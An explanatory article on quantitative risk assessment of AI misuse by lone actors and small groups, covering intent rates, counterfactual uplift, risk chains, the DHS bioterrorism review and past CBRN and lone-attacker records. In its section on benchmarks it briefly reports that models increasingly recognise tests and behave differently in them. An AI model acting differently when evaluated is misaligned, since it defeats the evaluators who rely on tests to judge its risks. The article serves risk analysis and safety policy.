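# Assessing the risk that individuals and small groups misuse AI to cause serious harm

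## What has to be estimated when the attackers are unknown

AI misuse risk assessment is the attempt to estimate how likely people are to use AI systems deliberately to cause harm, and how much harm would follow. The possible misusers range from governments with weapons programmes to people acting alone. Individuals and very small groups matter because a general-purpose AI system offers almost anyone help with specialist subjects, such as biology or computer security. Companies and governments use these assessments when deciding whether to release a system and which safeguards to put around it.

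Nobody can list in advance the individuals who might misuse AI. This changes both what an assessor has to estimate and which evidence is useful.

### Known adversaries and unknown individuals

An analyst assessing a state starts with a known adversary that has a budget, institutes and a history. For example, the US State Department judged in 2025 that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" biological weapons programme, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). Gabbard (2026), presenting the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment to the Senate as Director of National Intelligence, said North Korea might use such weapons during a conflict or in a clandestine attack. These judgements may be wrong, but they rest on evidence about the actor being assessed.

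The same statement mainly gives counts of domestic plotters. Gabbard reported at least three Islamist terrorist attacks in the United States in 2025 and at least 15 plotters whom law enforcement disrupted. Fox News' *Lone wolf attackers pose most likely terror threat* (2026) reported that the agencies regard lone attackers as the most likely terrorist threat to the US homeland. Yet the agencies cannot describe the aims and resources of next year's attacker as they can North Korea's. They can instead estimate the intent rate, which is the share of a population that would attempt a given kind of attack in a year.

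Dividing three attacks and 15 plotters by roughly 260 million American adults gives a rate of about 0.07 per million a year. This rate is crude because it covers one ideology, misses plots that nobody noticed, and combines every method of attack. To assess the risk from one rare and difficult method, an assessor needs to know what fraction of such people would choose it, and a single year's count is not enough to estimate that fraction.

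British practice allows both approaches. Under the criteria for the government's National Security Risk Assessment, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a risk qualifies if the evidence suggests at least a 1 in 100,000 probability of the event in the next year, or if there is credible evidence that potential perpetrators have the intent and the capability and that the country is vulnerable. The second route suits a state or a known organisation, but for people nobody has identified, an assessor has to rely mostly on the probability. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) then combines intent, capability and vulnerability into one percentage, the chance that the scenario happens at least once in two years. Accidents and natural hazards are assessed over five years. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that malicious threats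 get the shorter window because they can change much more quickly.

The intent rate for a destructive act may be above zero even when the act brings the attacker no benefit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a large population contains a wide spread of motives, including some people who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He calls them "the apocalyptic residual", a phrase that the forum post *Civilizational vulnerabilities* quotes. His argument doesn't establish how far above zero the rate is, but in a large population even a very low rate can mean that some people have the intent.

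*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) models the risk with two parameters: E, the number of entities able to end technical civilisation, and P, the yearly probability that any one of them does so. If they act independently, the median time to catastrophe is about 0.7/(E × P) years. For nuclear weapons, Sotos sets E at about 2, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For a hypothetical future genetic technique, he approximates E by the number of people who published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, roughly 180,000. By his formula, a median of at least 100 years requires a yearly probability no higher than about 1 in 290 for each leader, or about 1 in 26 million for each scientist.

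The absolute results deserve little weight because the model assumes that a catastrophic technique exists, that every author could use it and that every use succeeds. The comparison is more useful because it shows how much harder the probability is to judge for a large group. An analyst can study two leaders closely and argue about whether 1 in 290 is plausible, but studying individual scientists would not distinguish 1 in 26 million from 1 in 2.6 million, even though the second figure shortens the median to ten years.

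### Who counts as a lone or small actor

Here, a lone or small actor means one person or a very small group that does not act under the direction of a state or an organisation. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, limits such groups to five people. His examples include Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", and Omar Mateen, who had a jihadist motive but no formal links with the group Islamic State.

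Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, falls outside the limit because more than five of its members worked on its weapons. Righetti cites an estimate that the sect spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction, whereas the small actors in his taxonomy have budgets between $10,000 and $1 million. Including Aum gives an assessor a case of a non-state group that put years of money and skilled labour into such weapons. Excluding it leaves fewer serious attempts on record, makes the typical attacker poorer, and probably lowers the baseline estimate. Either choice is reasonable, but estimates from studies that choose differently are not directly comparable, because they cover different sets of attackers.

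The condition about direction is just as hard to apply. According to Gabbard, roughly half of the plotters disrupted in the United States in 2025 had some online contact with Islamist terrorists. Contact alone is not direction, but an assessor has to decide when encouragement and advice amount to direction, and that decision could change whether several of those 15 people belong in the category.

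If an AI system does work that once needed several specialists, three people may be able to carry out a project that used to take ten, and those three would count as a small actor. An assessor may therefore learn more about future small actors from past groups of more than five than the definition suggests.

A lone actor may be an expert rather than a novice (a person without specialist training in the field the attack would require). Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI suspected of the 2001 anthrax letters and whom Righetti also lists as a lone actor, was a professional anthrax researcher. An assessor therefore has to specify a threat model, meaning a particular combination of attacker, method, target and harm. "Bioterrorism" is too broad a category for a useful probability estimate.

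### Baseline and counterfactual risk in a toy example

Risk has two components, likelihood and severity: how often the harmful event happens, and how much harm it does when it happens. An invented example shows how the quantities fit together. Suppose that one million people have the skill and resources to carry out a certain attack, that the intent rate is one per million a year, and that an attempt has a 10% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is then

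1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 0.1 = 0.1 a year,

or one every ten years on average. If a successful attack kills 100 people, the expected loss is ten lives a year. This is the baseline risk, the risk that would exist without the AI system under assessment. (A fuller multiplication of this kind, with a probability for every step on the way to harm, is a risk chain.)

If an AI system doubles the number of capable people and nothing else changes, successful attacks rise to 0.2 a year and expected deaths to 20. The increase caused by the AI system, 0.1 attacks and ten expected deaths a year, is called the counterfactual or marginal risk. The chance of at least one successful attack in two years rises from about 18% to about 33%, which moves the risk from the second-highest likelihood band on the British scale (5–25%) to the highest.

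Holding everything else constant is a strong assumption, because the newly capable people may differ from those who already had the skill. They may be clumsier. They may also be more dangerous, since people who already want to attack have the most reason to use AI to fill gaps in their skill. Sotos points to the extreme case of a person who acquires the technology specifically to use it, whose probability of an attempt is 1.

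| Case | Capable people | Attempts a year | Successful attacks a year | Counterfactual risk (attacks a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 million | 1 | 0.1 | – |
| AI adds a million people who resemble the first million | 2 million | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| AI adds a million people whose attempts succeed 2% of the time | 2 million | 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| AI adds a million people who are five times as likely to try | 2 million | 6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

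AI doubles the number of capable people in each of the last three rows, yet the added risk varies by a factor of 25. The intent rate matters even when it is the same for everyone. If it were one per hundred million, the plain doubling would add 0.001 attacks a year instead of 0.1. A controlled trial can measure uplift, which is how much better a person performs with the AI than with the tools they would otherwise use. It cannot show how many people in the population want to attack, and the estimated risk scales with that number.

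"Without the AI" is also ambiguous. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, uses a baseline of attackers who make little or no use of AI. That baseline is suited to estimating how much risk AI as a whole has added. A company about to release another system needs to estimate how much risk that system would add when attackers can already use the systems on the market. If an existing system has doubled the number of people capable of an attack, a new one of equal ability may add almost nothing, even though AI as a whole has added 0.1 attacks a year.

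### Why a high test score is not a risk estimate

Much of the public evidence about dangerous capabilities consists of benchmarks, which are standardised sets of questions or tasks that developers use to score their systems. If a system's score on a biology benchmark rises from 50% to 90%, that doesn't directly change any of the numbers in the toy example. The assessor still has to work out whether lack of knowledge was holding people back, how many of them could now do something they couldn't do before, and whether any of them would try.

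Someone has to convert benchmark results into estimates of risk, because many companies tie their safeguards to capability thresholds, levels of AI ability at which they commit to added protection. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses benchmark results as indicators and has experts estimate the value of each risk factor that corresponds to a given result. SaferAI's cyber study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), does this separately for each factor. For example, it uses a coding benchmark as a proxy for ability at the step of writing malware, and the score informs a judgement about that factor only.

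Scores are also imperfect measures of ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that benchmarks saturate, with many systems scoring too close to the top to be told apart. It adds that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them, and that test conditions differ from real use. Some of these errors overstate a system's ability and others understate it, so an assessor cannot correct for them with a standard discount.

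### Spreading skills and raising the ceiling

AI could add risk in ways other than doubling the capable population. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguished large language models, which might help non-experts do what experts can already do, from biological design tools, specialised systems that might increase the maximum harm possible. In the toy example, AI that spreads existing skills increases the number of capable people, while AI that extends what the most skilled can do makes attacks more severe, though perhaps only those by a very small group.

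The smaller group can still account for most of the total. If 10,000 top specialists have the same intent rate of one per million and a 50% chance of success, they produce 0.005 successful attacks a year, or half an expected death at 100 deaths per attack. If AI raises the toll to 10,000 deaths per attack, the expected loss becomes 50 deaths a year, an increase about five times as large as the one from doubling the general population. Tracking only the frequency of attacks would miss this increase because the likelihood of an attack does not change.

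Righetti mainly estimates the spread of known skills, so he suggests reading his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from systems at a given level of ability. Sandbrink expected language models and design tools to converge, which could both make more harmful biological agents possible and put them within reach of more people. These effects would multiply, so twice as many capable people and ten times the harm per attack would give twenty times the expected loss.

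### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Anyone estimating such numbers for a real system first needs to know what kind of evidence they have. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) sort research on misuse into three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use. They call the AI system X and the malicious use Y.

Plausibility is whether X can do Y even once. Testers usually assess it by red-teaming, which means acting as an adversary and trying to get the harmful result. They can do this before release, without waiting for the public to be harmed. A success shows that the misuse is plausible, but a failure does not rule it out, because a better prompt, extra tools or further training might have produced the result. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. They suggest a safety margin, by which testers should treat the misuse as plausible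 if the system comes close enough to Y that known improvements could get it there.

Performance concerns how well X does Y, including how reliably, cheaply and easily. It can be assessed through benchmarks, experiments and comparisons with other tools. In one field experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, researchers sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators answered the AI-written letters only a few per cent less often, which suggests that somebody could fake public opinion this way. Comparison with alternatives is essential. In 2023 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens, and the exercise drew attention from policymakers. Goldstein and Sastry argue that it could not support a conclusion about added risk because it did not compare the chatbots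 with a search engine. Later studies that did measure uplift had more mixed results.

Even a careful performance study does not show who will attempt the misuse. Evidence of how people misuse AI in practice comes from companies that monitor their own services, journalists and outside investigators who trace particular cases, and researchers who compile databases of incidents. This kind of evidence can overturn an assumption about the attacker. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s US government analysts feared public encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals who used encryption to hide. A major weakness of such evidence is that investigators see only the misuse they detect, and careful attackers may differ systematically from careless ones. Past use is also an uncertain guide to how people will use a more capable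 system.

Each stage informs a different part of the toy example. Plausibility tests show whether there is an AI effect to estimate, performance studies help estimate how many people become capable and how often they succeed, and only observed use provides direct evidence of intent. The stages match the example loosely because Goldstein and Sastry want to estimate the likelihood that people will use a system for a malicious purpose, and a person who consults a chatbot about an attack and then fails has still used it. They also write mainly about human users, not systems that act with little supervision, and their method can reduce uncertainty only about misuses that somebody has thought to investigate.

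CSET, the Georgetown University centre where Goldstein works, states in its summary that the framework leaves severity to other research. This keeps the framework general enough to cover both propaganda and pathogens, but it means that strong evidence of misuse is not evidence of a large risk. Fraudulent emails are common enough for investigators to observe many of them, but each usually does little harm. An attack that might kill thousands may not occur for a long time, and its absence would be only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the yearly probability were 1 in 100, there would still be a 96% chance of seeing no such attack in four years.

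## How risk models are built, and the case against them

Models that multiply the number of people by the probabilities that they intend harm and succeed come from safety engineering, especially the study of nuclear reactors. Much of the dispute about these models concerns how well the method works when the hazard is a person who can choose, rather than a machine.

### From reactor accidents to attackers

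Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? They defined risk as the full list of answers, in which each scenario has a probability and a measure of damage. They objected to the usual practice of defining risk as probability times consequence because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent minor accident.

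An invented example shows what the shorthand leaves out. One kind of attack has a 5% chance of happening in a year and would kill 10 people, a second has a 1% chance and would kill 1,000, and a third has a 0.01% chance and would kill 100,000. Expected deaths come to 20.5 a year. The third attack accounts for nearly half of that total, though it has only about a 10% chance of happening in a thousand years. Kaplan and Garrick preferred a curve that shows the chance of reaching or exceeding each level of damage. In this example, the annual chance is about 6% for 10 or more deaths, 1% for 1,000 or more, and 0.01% for 100,000.

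Critics of reactor studies complained that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick answered by adding a category for scenarios nobody has thought of, and estimating its probability from the years of operation so far without such an event. This is reasonable for a fleet of similar reactors, but it helps less with AI misuse, because the past years without an unforeseen attack were years with weaker AI systems.

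The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) adopted a shorter formula when it had to divide counter-terrorism grants among states and cities. The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Homeland Security's Risk Assessment Methodology* (2007) describes three stages. Officials first measured risk by population alone. In 2004 and 2005 they added up threat, critical infrastructure and population density, and from 2006 they multiplied:

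risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. Multiplying the three makes more sense than adding them, since a place that nobody would attack has no terrorism risk however many people live there. But the department could not tell how vulnerability differed between areas, so in 2007 it in effect gave every area a vulnerability of one, which left only threat and consequence to distinguish them.

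A single number for threat also leaves out who the attacker is. Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) asked whether the many actors with few resources or the few with great resources pose the greater biological risk. In their model, an actor must pass every step in a chain from intent to a biological event. The chance of passing a step rises along an S-shaped curve with the actor's power, and power is distributed according to a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. Sandberg and Nelson found that a powerful actor would be the likely perpetrator if an event occurred, but that weaker actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators as the number of steps falls.

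A cruder version with two groups shows why. Suppose a million weak actors each have a 10% chance of passing any given step, and a hundred strong ones each have a 90% chance. Everyone is equally likely to try.

| Steps | Weak actors who would succeed if all tried | Strong actors who would succeed if all tried | Chance that a successful attacker is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 53 | 2% |
| 5 | 10 | 59 | 14% |
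| 4 | 100 | 66 | 60% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 73 | 93% |

Removing a step multiplies the weak actors' successes by ten and the strong actors' by only 1.1. If AI did one of five steps for everybody, nearly all the added risk would come from weak actors, who contributed little to the risk before.

### The general formula

To generalise, an assessor divides the population into groups whose members have similar ability and intent. One person's yearly chance of carrying out a successful attack is the intent rate times the success rate. Multiplying by the number of people gives the group's expected attacks, and adding the groups gives the total:

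expected successful attacks a year = sum over groups of (people × intent rate × success rate).

The success rate is calculated by multiplying the chances of passing each step. Multiplying each group's expected number of successful attacks by the harm each one causes gives expected harm. Righetti's biological estimate and SaferAI's cyber models both work this way.

An expected number is not a probability, and it can be greater than one. The chance of at least one attack follows from the chance of none. If each of n people has a small chance q of succeeding, and they act independently, the chance that nobody succeeds is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−nq). Across groups these chances multiply, so the exponents add up to the expected total, and

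chance of at least one attack = 1 − e^(−expected attacks).

This is how the toy example's 0.1 attacks a year became an 18% chance over two years.

If attackers influence one another, the first formula still holds, provided the rates are right, but the second fails. For example, if attacks inspire imitators and come in clusters of five, an average of 0.1 attacks a year means one cluster every fifty years. The yearly chance of at least one attack is then 2%, not the 9.5% that the second formula gives.

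Uncertainty about the rate causes a similar error. If an assessor thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 0.01 or 1 attack a year, putting the average, 0.505, into the formula gives a 40% chance of at least one attack. The correct answer is 32%, the average of the 1% and 63% chances that the two rates give. Kaplan and Garrick dealt with this by separating frequency (how often an event would happen over many repetitions) from probability (a measure of what somebody knows). An assessor can then put a probability distribution over the unknown frequency. Analysts usually carry this through a model by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to find the range of results.

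### Correlated steps and correlated intent

The formula is only as accurate as the rates an assessor puts into it, and the easiest mistake is to multiply averages. Suppose 1,000 people attempt an attack with three hard steps. A hundred of them are skilled and have a 90% chance of passing each step, while the other 900 have a 10% chance. About 90 skilled and 90 unskilled people will pass the first step, a pass rate of 18%. An assessor who applies 18% to all three steps will expect about six successes (0.18³ × 1,000), but the correct figure is about 74, nearly all of them by skilled people.

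The true figure is about 74. Half of those who reach the second step are skilled, so the pass rate there is 50%, and at the third step it is 82%. Multiplying the first-step averages ignores the fact that someone who has passed one hard step is more likely to pass the next.

Treating the steps as independent can also exaggerate what AI adds. Suppose an AI system raises the unskilled people's pass rate at the first step from 10% to 50% and helps with nothing else. The overall first-step rate triples, to 54%, so an assessor who assumes independence will estimate that successes also triple, from about six to about 17. In fact, most of the people the AI helped fail at a later step, and successes rise only from about 74 to 77. The assessor's baseline is therefore about 12 times too low, and the estimate of the AI's contribution is about three times too high. A trial that measures uplift at one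 step is poor evidence about the whole chain unless the assessor also knows how the same people would do at the other steps.

An assessor can correct for this by asking specialists what share of the people who reach each step complete it, or by splitting the population by skill and calculating the chain of steps separately for each group. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, which takes the second approach, the steps are independent for actors of equal power, but more powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each one.

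Risk models also need to account for how intent varies with ability. Suppose ten people in a population of one million attempt an attack each year. One percent of the population is able to carry out the attack and would succeed half the time, while everyone else would fail. If able people are as likely to try as anyone else, they make 1% of the attempts, and the expected number of successful attacks is 0.05 a year. If they are more likely to try and make 10% of the attempts, the figure is 0.5. If they are unusually reluctant and make 0.1% of the attempts, it is 0.005. The risk varies a hundredfold across these cases, even though the number of attempts and the number of able people stay the same.

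This correlation could be positive or negative. People who want to cause harm may train for it, but long training also gives people colleagues and a career to lose. Records of past attempts are the obvious evidence, though successful attacks by capable people may be too rare to settle the question.

### Attackers who choose

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a bioterrorism risk assessment that ranked 28 biological agents. It used an event tree, a diagram that branches at every step between a group's decision to attack and the resulting harm. Specialists estimated the probability of each branch, including which agent and target the terrorists would choose. A committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the assessment in 2008 and recommended against basing decisions on it until DHS had corrected its deficiencies.

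The committee's main objection was that the analysis should calculate the probability of an adversary's choice, not take it as an input. Terrorists, unlike earthquakes, look at the defences and pick what serves their aims. Suppose nine possible attacks would each kill 10 people and a tenth would kill 1,000. Specialists who think all ten equally likely will expect 109 deaths from an attack, but an attacker who knows the death tolls and wants to kill as many people as possible will choose the tenth and kill 1,000.

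The review also found that DHS had miscalculated the expected number of repeated attacks, and that its disease models needed data that did not exist. It added that every assumption and parameter would change after a first attack. The same is true of any risk chain, so an estimate of the chance of a first attack is more reliable than an estimate of the number of attacks over several decades.

Some members of the committee made a weaker argument in Parnell, Borio and colleagues' *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). They wrote that before September 2001, specialists would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as a target and to aircraft as the weapon, and that multiplying them would have made the risk look insignificant. The mistake in this example is to judge one scenario alone. Any one scenario among thousands deserves a small probability,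 but a complete model adds the scenarios together, and the total may not be small.

DHS (2008) replied to a draft of the review that its analysts had considered terrorists' aims when they estimated probabilities. It also criticised the proposed alternative, which assumed that an adversary always knows which choices will do the most damage. DHS argued that even the US government, after a decade of sophisticated modelling, could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack. A realistic model would need data on the consequences attackers expect, which nobody has. DHS admitted one mathematical error but said it had not affected the results. After the final review, it promised to adopt the recommendations that were ["credible, substantiated and actionable"](DHS).

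DHS had the stronger argument in this exchange for lone actors and small groups. Few of them could work out which option is deadliest, and they don't all want the same thing, so the frequency with which many people choose each option is a more natural input for them than for one organisation with a strategy. The committee's suggestions, in the chapter *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, included a decision tree in which the attacker always takes the most damaging branch and a model in which the defender invests, the attacker observes and chooses, and the defender then limits the damage. Both need a stated objective for the attacker, which an assessor does not have for a person nobody has identified. The committee's view of attackers would fit lone actors better if AI helped them compare their options.

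Brown and Cox (2011) took the objection further in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. (Gerald Brown had sat on the committee.) They argued that an estimate can become wrong if attackers read it and avoid whatever it ranks as most likely. It can also be self-fulfilling if unsure attackers copy the option that the defender's specialists rank as most likely to succeed.

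Secrecy would prevent both, but not their next problem, in which the attacker learns something the defender doesn't know. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the toll of one attack to 100,000, or the toll of both to 200,000. If the attacker simply picks the better odds, he picks B, and the defender should spend everything on B. But perhaps the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, and switch to A if it would not. Expected deaths under each assumption follow from Brown and Cox's figures:

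| Defence | Attacker cannot investigate B | Attacker can investigate B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox recommend a robust decision, which is the one whose worst case is least bad. Here that means splitting the defences, although this doubles expected deaths if the attacker cannot investigate.

They also suggest that better-informed attackers may pose less of a threat, because such attackers give up on plans that would fail. In their example, an uninformed attacker always attacks and succeeds 60% of the time. An attacker who can investigate both options attacks only 72% of the time, but all of those attacks succeed, so there are fewer attempts but more successful attacks. An assessor who counted only attempts could wrongly conclude that an AI system that gives attackers good advice reduces the risk.

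In another example, past data make the harder type of attack look easier. Elite attackers succeeded 50% of the time with type A and 91% with type B, and ordinary attackers succeeded 5% of the time with A and 10% with B, so B is easier for both groups. But elite attackers made nearly all their attempts with A, and ordinary attackers made most of theirs with B, so the overall success rate is 46% for A and only 11% for B. A defender who strengthens A may push attackers towards B. This is the problem of correlated ability again, and splitting the data by skill would solve it if the defender knew which attackers were elite.

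Barry Ezell, a risk analyst who defended the method, answered that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox replied that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they don't have. They are right, but a probability can still be useful. Kaplan and Garrick argued that people with too little data have to use probability, because it is the language for stating how little they know. Making a robust decision doesn't require one exact probability, but it does require a range of possible ones. A company cannot learn from a worst case whether an AI system adds one expected death a year or a thousand.

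The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted dividing risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence, but rejected simply multiplying the three to calculate terrorism risk. An assessor can still multiply probabilities that depend on one another if each is conditional on the ones before it. Feedback is harder to handle, because a defence that lowers vulnerability in one place may raise the threat in another. The assessor can at least redo the calculation after each change in defences, with new estimates of what attackers would do.

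### Single numbers, bands and words

In *The Role of Quantitative Risk Assessments for Characterizing Risk and Uncertainty*, Aven and Renn (2009) favoured a semi-quantitative approach to problems with large possible consequences and large uncertainties, particularly terrorism. This approach adds a description of the uncertainty to the numbers. Aven (2010) lists what such a description contains: the events, their consequences, a subjective probability, the uncertainties, and the background knowledge behind the probability, including its assumptions. Two assessors may both write "1%", one after studying a century of flood records and the other after discussing a weapon that nobody has ever used. A decision-maker should treat those figures differently, but can do so only if the assessors record how they reached them.

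A probability distribution can show part of the difference, since the second assessor's would be wider, but it does not show that the whole estimate depends on, say, one supplier continuing to check its customers. A written account of uncertainty, however, does not specify how much weight a decision-maker should give it, and two readers may reach opposite decisions from it.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, estimate risk in broad bands. The assessor starts from aspects of an AI system, such as its capabilities and knowledge, and traces the paths by which each could lead to harm in society. For each path, the assessor chooses a band of likelihood and a band of severity, and records the evidence and assumptions behind the choice. A band may span a factor of ten. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card. Wisakanto and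 colleagues argue that new and rare events lack the records an insurer would use to calculate an exact probability, so giving a precise figure would imply more knowledge than anyone has.

Bands widen quickly when an assessor multiplies them. Suppose that between 100,000 and a million people could carry out an attack, that between one in ten million and one in a million of them would try each year, and that between 1% and 10% of attempts would succeed. Each band covers a factor of ten. Their product runs from 0.0001 to 0.1 successful attacks a year, a factor of a thousand.

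The extremes require all three inputs to be at the same end of their ranges. If the inputs are independent, and every part of each range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, there is a 90% chance that the result lies between about 0.0005 and 0.02. This 90% credible interval spans a factor of about 46. But if the same cautious specialist supplied all three ranges, the errors probably run in the same direction, and the wider range between the extremes better reflects the uncertainty.

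A point estimate for the same attack, taken from the middle of each range, would be about 0.003 a year. It is easy to compare with other risks and to check for arithmetic mistakes, but on its own it doesn't show the thousandfold range. A verbal rating shows even less. Paté-Cornell (2025) describes qualitative results as adjectives, such as a "small" risk or one "bigger than" another. An assessor can't multiply "small" by "severe", and one reader may take "small" to mean one chance in a hundred and another one in a million. Verbal ratings are still useful for sorting threats early on, when the assessor knows only that some matter more than others.

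Bands can also misrepresent how much risk AI adds. If a band runs from 0.01 to 0.1 attacks a year, a system that doubles the risk from 0.02 to 0.04 leaves the rating unchanged, while one that raises it from 0.09 to 0.11 moves it up a band. An assessor can avoid this by using a band for the baseline risk and separately estimating how much the AI system multiplies it. If the baseline is 0.001 to 0.01 attacks a year and the system multiplies the risk by 1.5 to 3, it adds 0.0005 to 0.02 attacks a year. This range is wide mostly because the baseline is uncertain, so better evidence about past attacks would narrow it more than another test of the AI system would.

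## What past attacks and plots show

Records of past attacks and plots are the main evidence about baseline risk. The number of attempts per person per year gives an intent rate, and the share of attempts that succeeded gives a success rate. The death tolls of successful attacks show how severe such attacks tend to be. These figures are easy to calculate, but it is harder to decide what counts as an attempt and which population the attackers came from, and to estimate how many plots never became public.

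### Attempts to obtain unconventional weapons

The National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), at the University of Maryland, keeps a database of non-state actors who pursued chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Righetti found 581 attempts to obtain such a weapon in the database, of which 263 (45%) succeeded. Individuals succeeded in 21 of 82 attempts (26%), and in 10 of 48 (21%) when they wanted a biological agent. Because these samples are small, the true success rate for individuals could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 36% overall, and from about 12% to 34% for biological agents, allowing only for chance.

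The definition of success matters at least as much. According to the online magazine War on the Rocks, the database's lowest category, a plot, covers everything from a group discussing a CBRN agent to a failed attempt to get one. Possession means obtaining an agent without using it, and an attack means using one. If discussion alone counts as an attempt, the success rate will understate how often serious attempts succeed.

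START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors* reports attacks instead of acquisitions. Of the events between 1990 and 2011, 51% of those by lone actors and small independent cells ended in an attack, against 42% of those by formal organisations. Lone actors and small cells therefore look more successful than organisations at carrying out attacks, even though individuals look less successful than average at acquiring agents. An attacker must have an agent before using it, so the 26% acquisition figure and the 51% attack figure cannot describe the same people under the same definitions. START's inclusion of small cells and its shorter period may explain some of the gap. An assessor who used either figure without checking it could be wrong by a factor of two.

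In *Foundational Datasets*, Binder (2025) later counted 593 events up to 2024, including 284 attacks or attempted attacks. Formal organisations account for 64% of the events and individuals for 14%. Most attackers used chemicals. Only 28 of the attacks involved a biological agent, and since 2011 every biological attack has used a toxin, a poison that cannot spread from person to person. Binder concludes that these attackers generally lack significant chemical or biological skills, and that sophisticated biological plots are extremely rare and limited to criminals with inside access.

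The 21% figure is limited evidence about contagious viruses, because the agent was a toxin in 35 of the 48 cases of individuals pursuing biological agents. Extracting a poison from a plant takes some skill, but little of the skill that virology requires.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

A success rate treats all attempts alike, although the attackers differed greatly in their aims and capabilities. Aum Shinrikyo had an apocalyptic motive and, as described earlier, tens of millions of dollars to spend on weapons. Its nerve gas killed people, but its attempts to make and spread botulinum toxin failed, plausibly because its members could not keep their equipment sterile. A lone actor has far less money and help, which is a reason to expect a low success rate. However, if Righetti's explanation is right, the sect failed at ordinary laboratory practice, and an assessor has to judge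 whether good advice would have solved that problem or whether it required hands-on experience.

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. The FBI suspected Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher. The motive attributed to him was to win political support for his vaccine research, which would not have required mass killing. On this account, Ivins had the skill that Aum Shinrikyo's leaders lacked but did not share their wish to kill on a huge scale.

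The two may rarely go together, which would keep the baseline low, but two cases are very little evidence for that. In a study reported by Maryland Today, Guarrieri and Meisel found no evidence that education affects whether an extremist pursues chemical or biological weapons. Their study was exploratory, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. The main Maryland database covers ideological attackers, and a scientist who wanted to protect a research programme fits that description poorly. An assessor who relied on it alone could miss the most skilled kind of attacker.

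Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread between people, which makes sense for groups with supporters to protect. Lone attackers have fewer allies to protect, so they may be less inhibited than organisations, but they may also be less capable. If so, estimates based on records dominated by organisations would overstate how often individuals succeed and understate how often they intend serious harm.

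### How lone attackers give themselves away

An attacker also has to avoid being caught. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) studied 119 lone-actor terrorists and found no uniform profile. The attacks were rarely impulsive, and other people generally knew about the attacker's grievance, beliefs or intentions. In 64% of cases, family or friends knew that the person intended to take part in terrorism.

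*Lone Wolf Terrorism in America* (Hamm and Spaaij, 2015) collected 98 American cases between 1940 and 2013. After excluding 15 police stings, it found that the perpetrators broadcast their intent in 84% of the 38 cases up to 2000 and 76% of the 45 cases afterwards. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) looked at 55 attackers and plotters in Europe and North America. It found that 86% told others about their extremist convictions and 58% gave the impression of being involved in something suspicious and possibly violent, but only 26% revealed specific plans. Only 26% took steps to keep the plot secret.

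Estimates of the share of attackers who give themselves away range from a quarter to more than four fifths, depending largely on what counts as doing so. Hamm and Spaaij, for example, include statements that only imply an attack. The studies also overlap. Schuurman and colleagues took 43 of their 55 cases from the set of 119, choosing those with the most information about preparation. Attackers who talk leave more information behind, so this choice probably raised the percentages.

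Righetti uses these figures as a rough upper bound on operational success, which rests on the doubtful assumption that anyone who reveals a specific plan will fail. Of the 55 people in the Schuurman study, 74% carried out an attack, though some of those attacks failed in execution. Warnings can also come too late. On the morning that Paul Ciancia opened fire at Los Angeles airport in 2013, he sent his brother messages suggesting suicide. His father called the police, and officers arrived at Ciancia's flat six minutes after the call reached Los Angeles, but the shooting had started about 45 minutes earlier.

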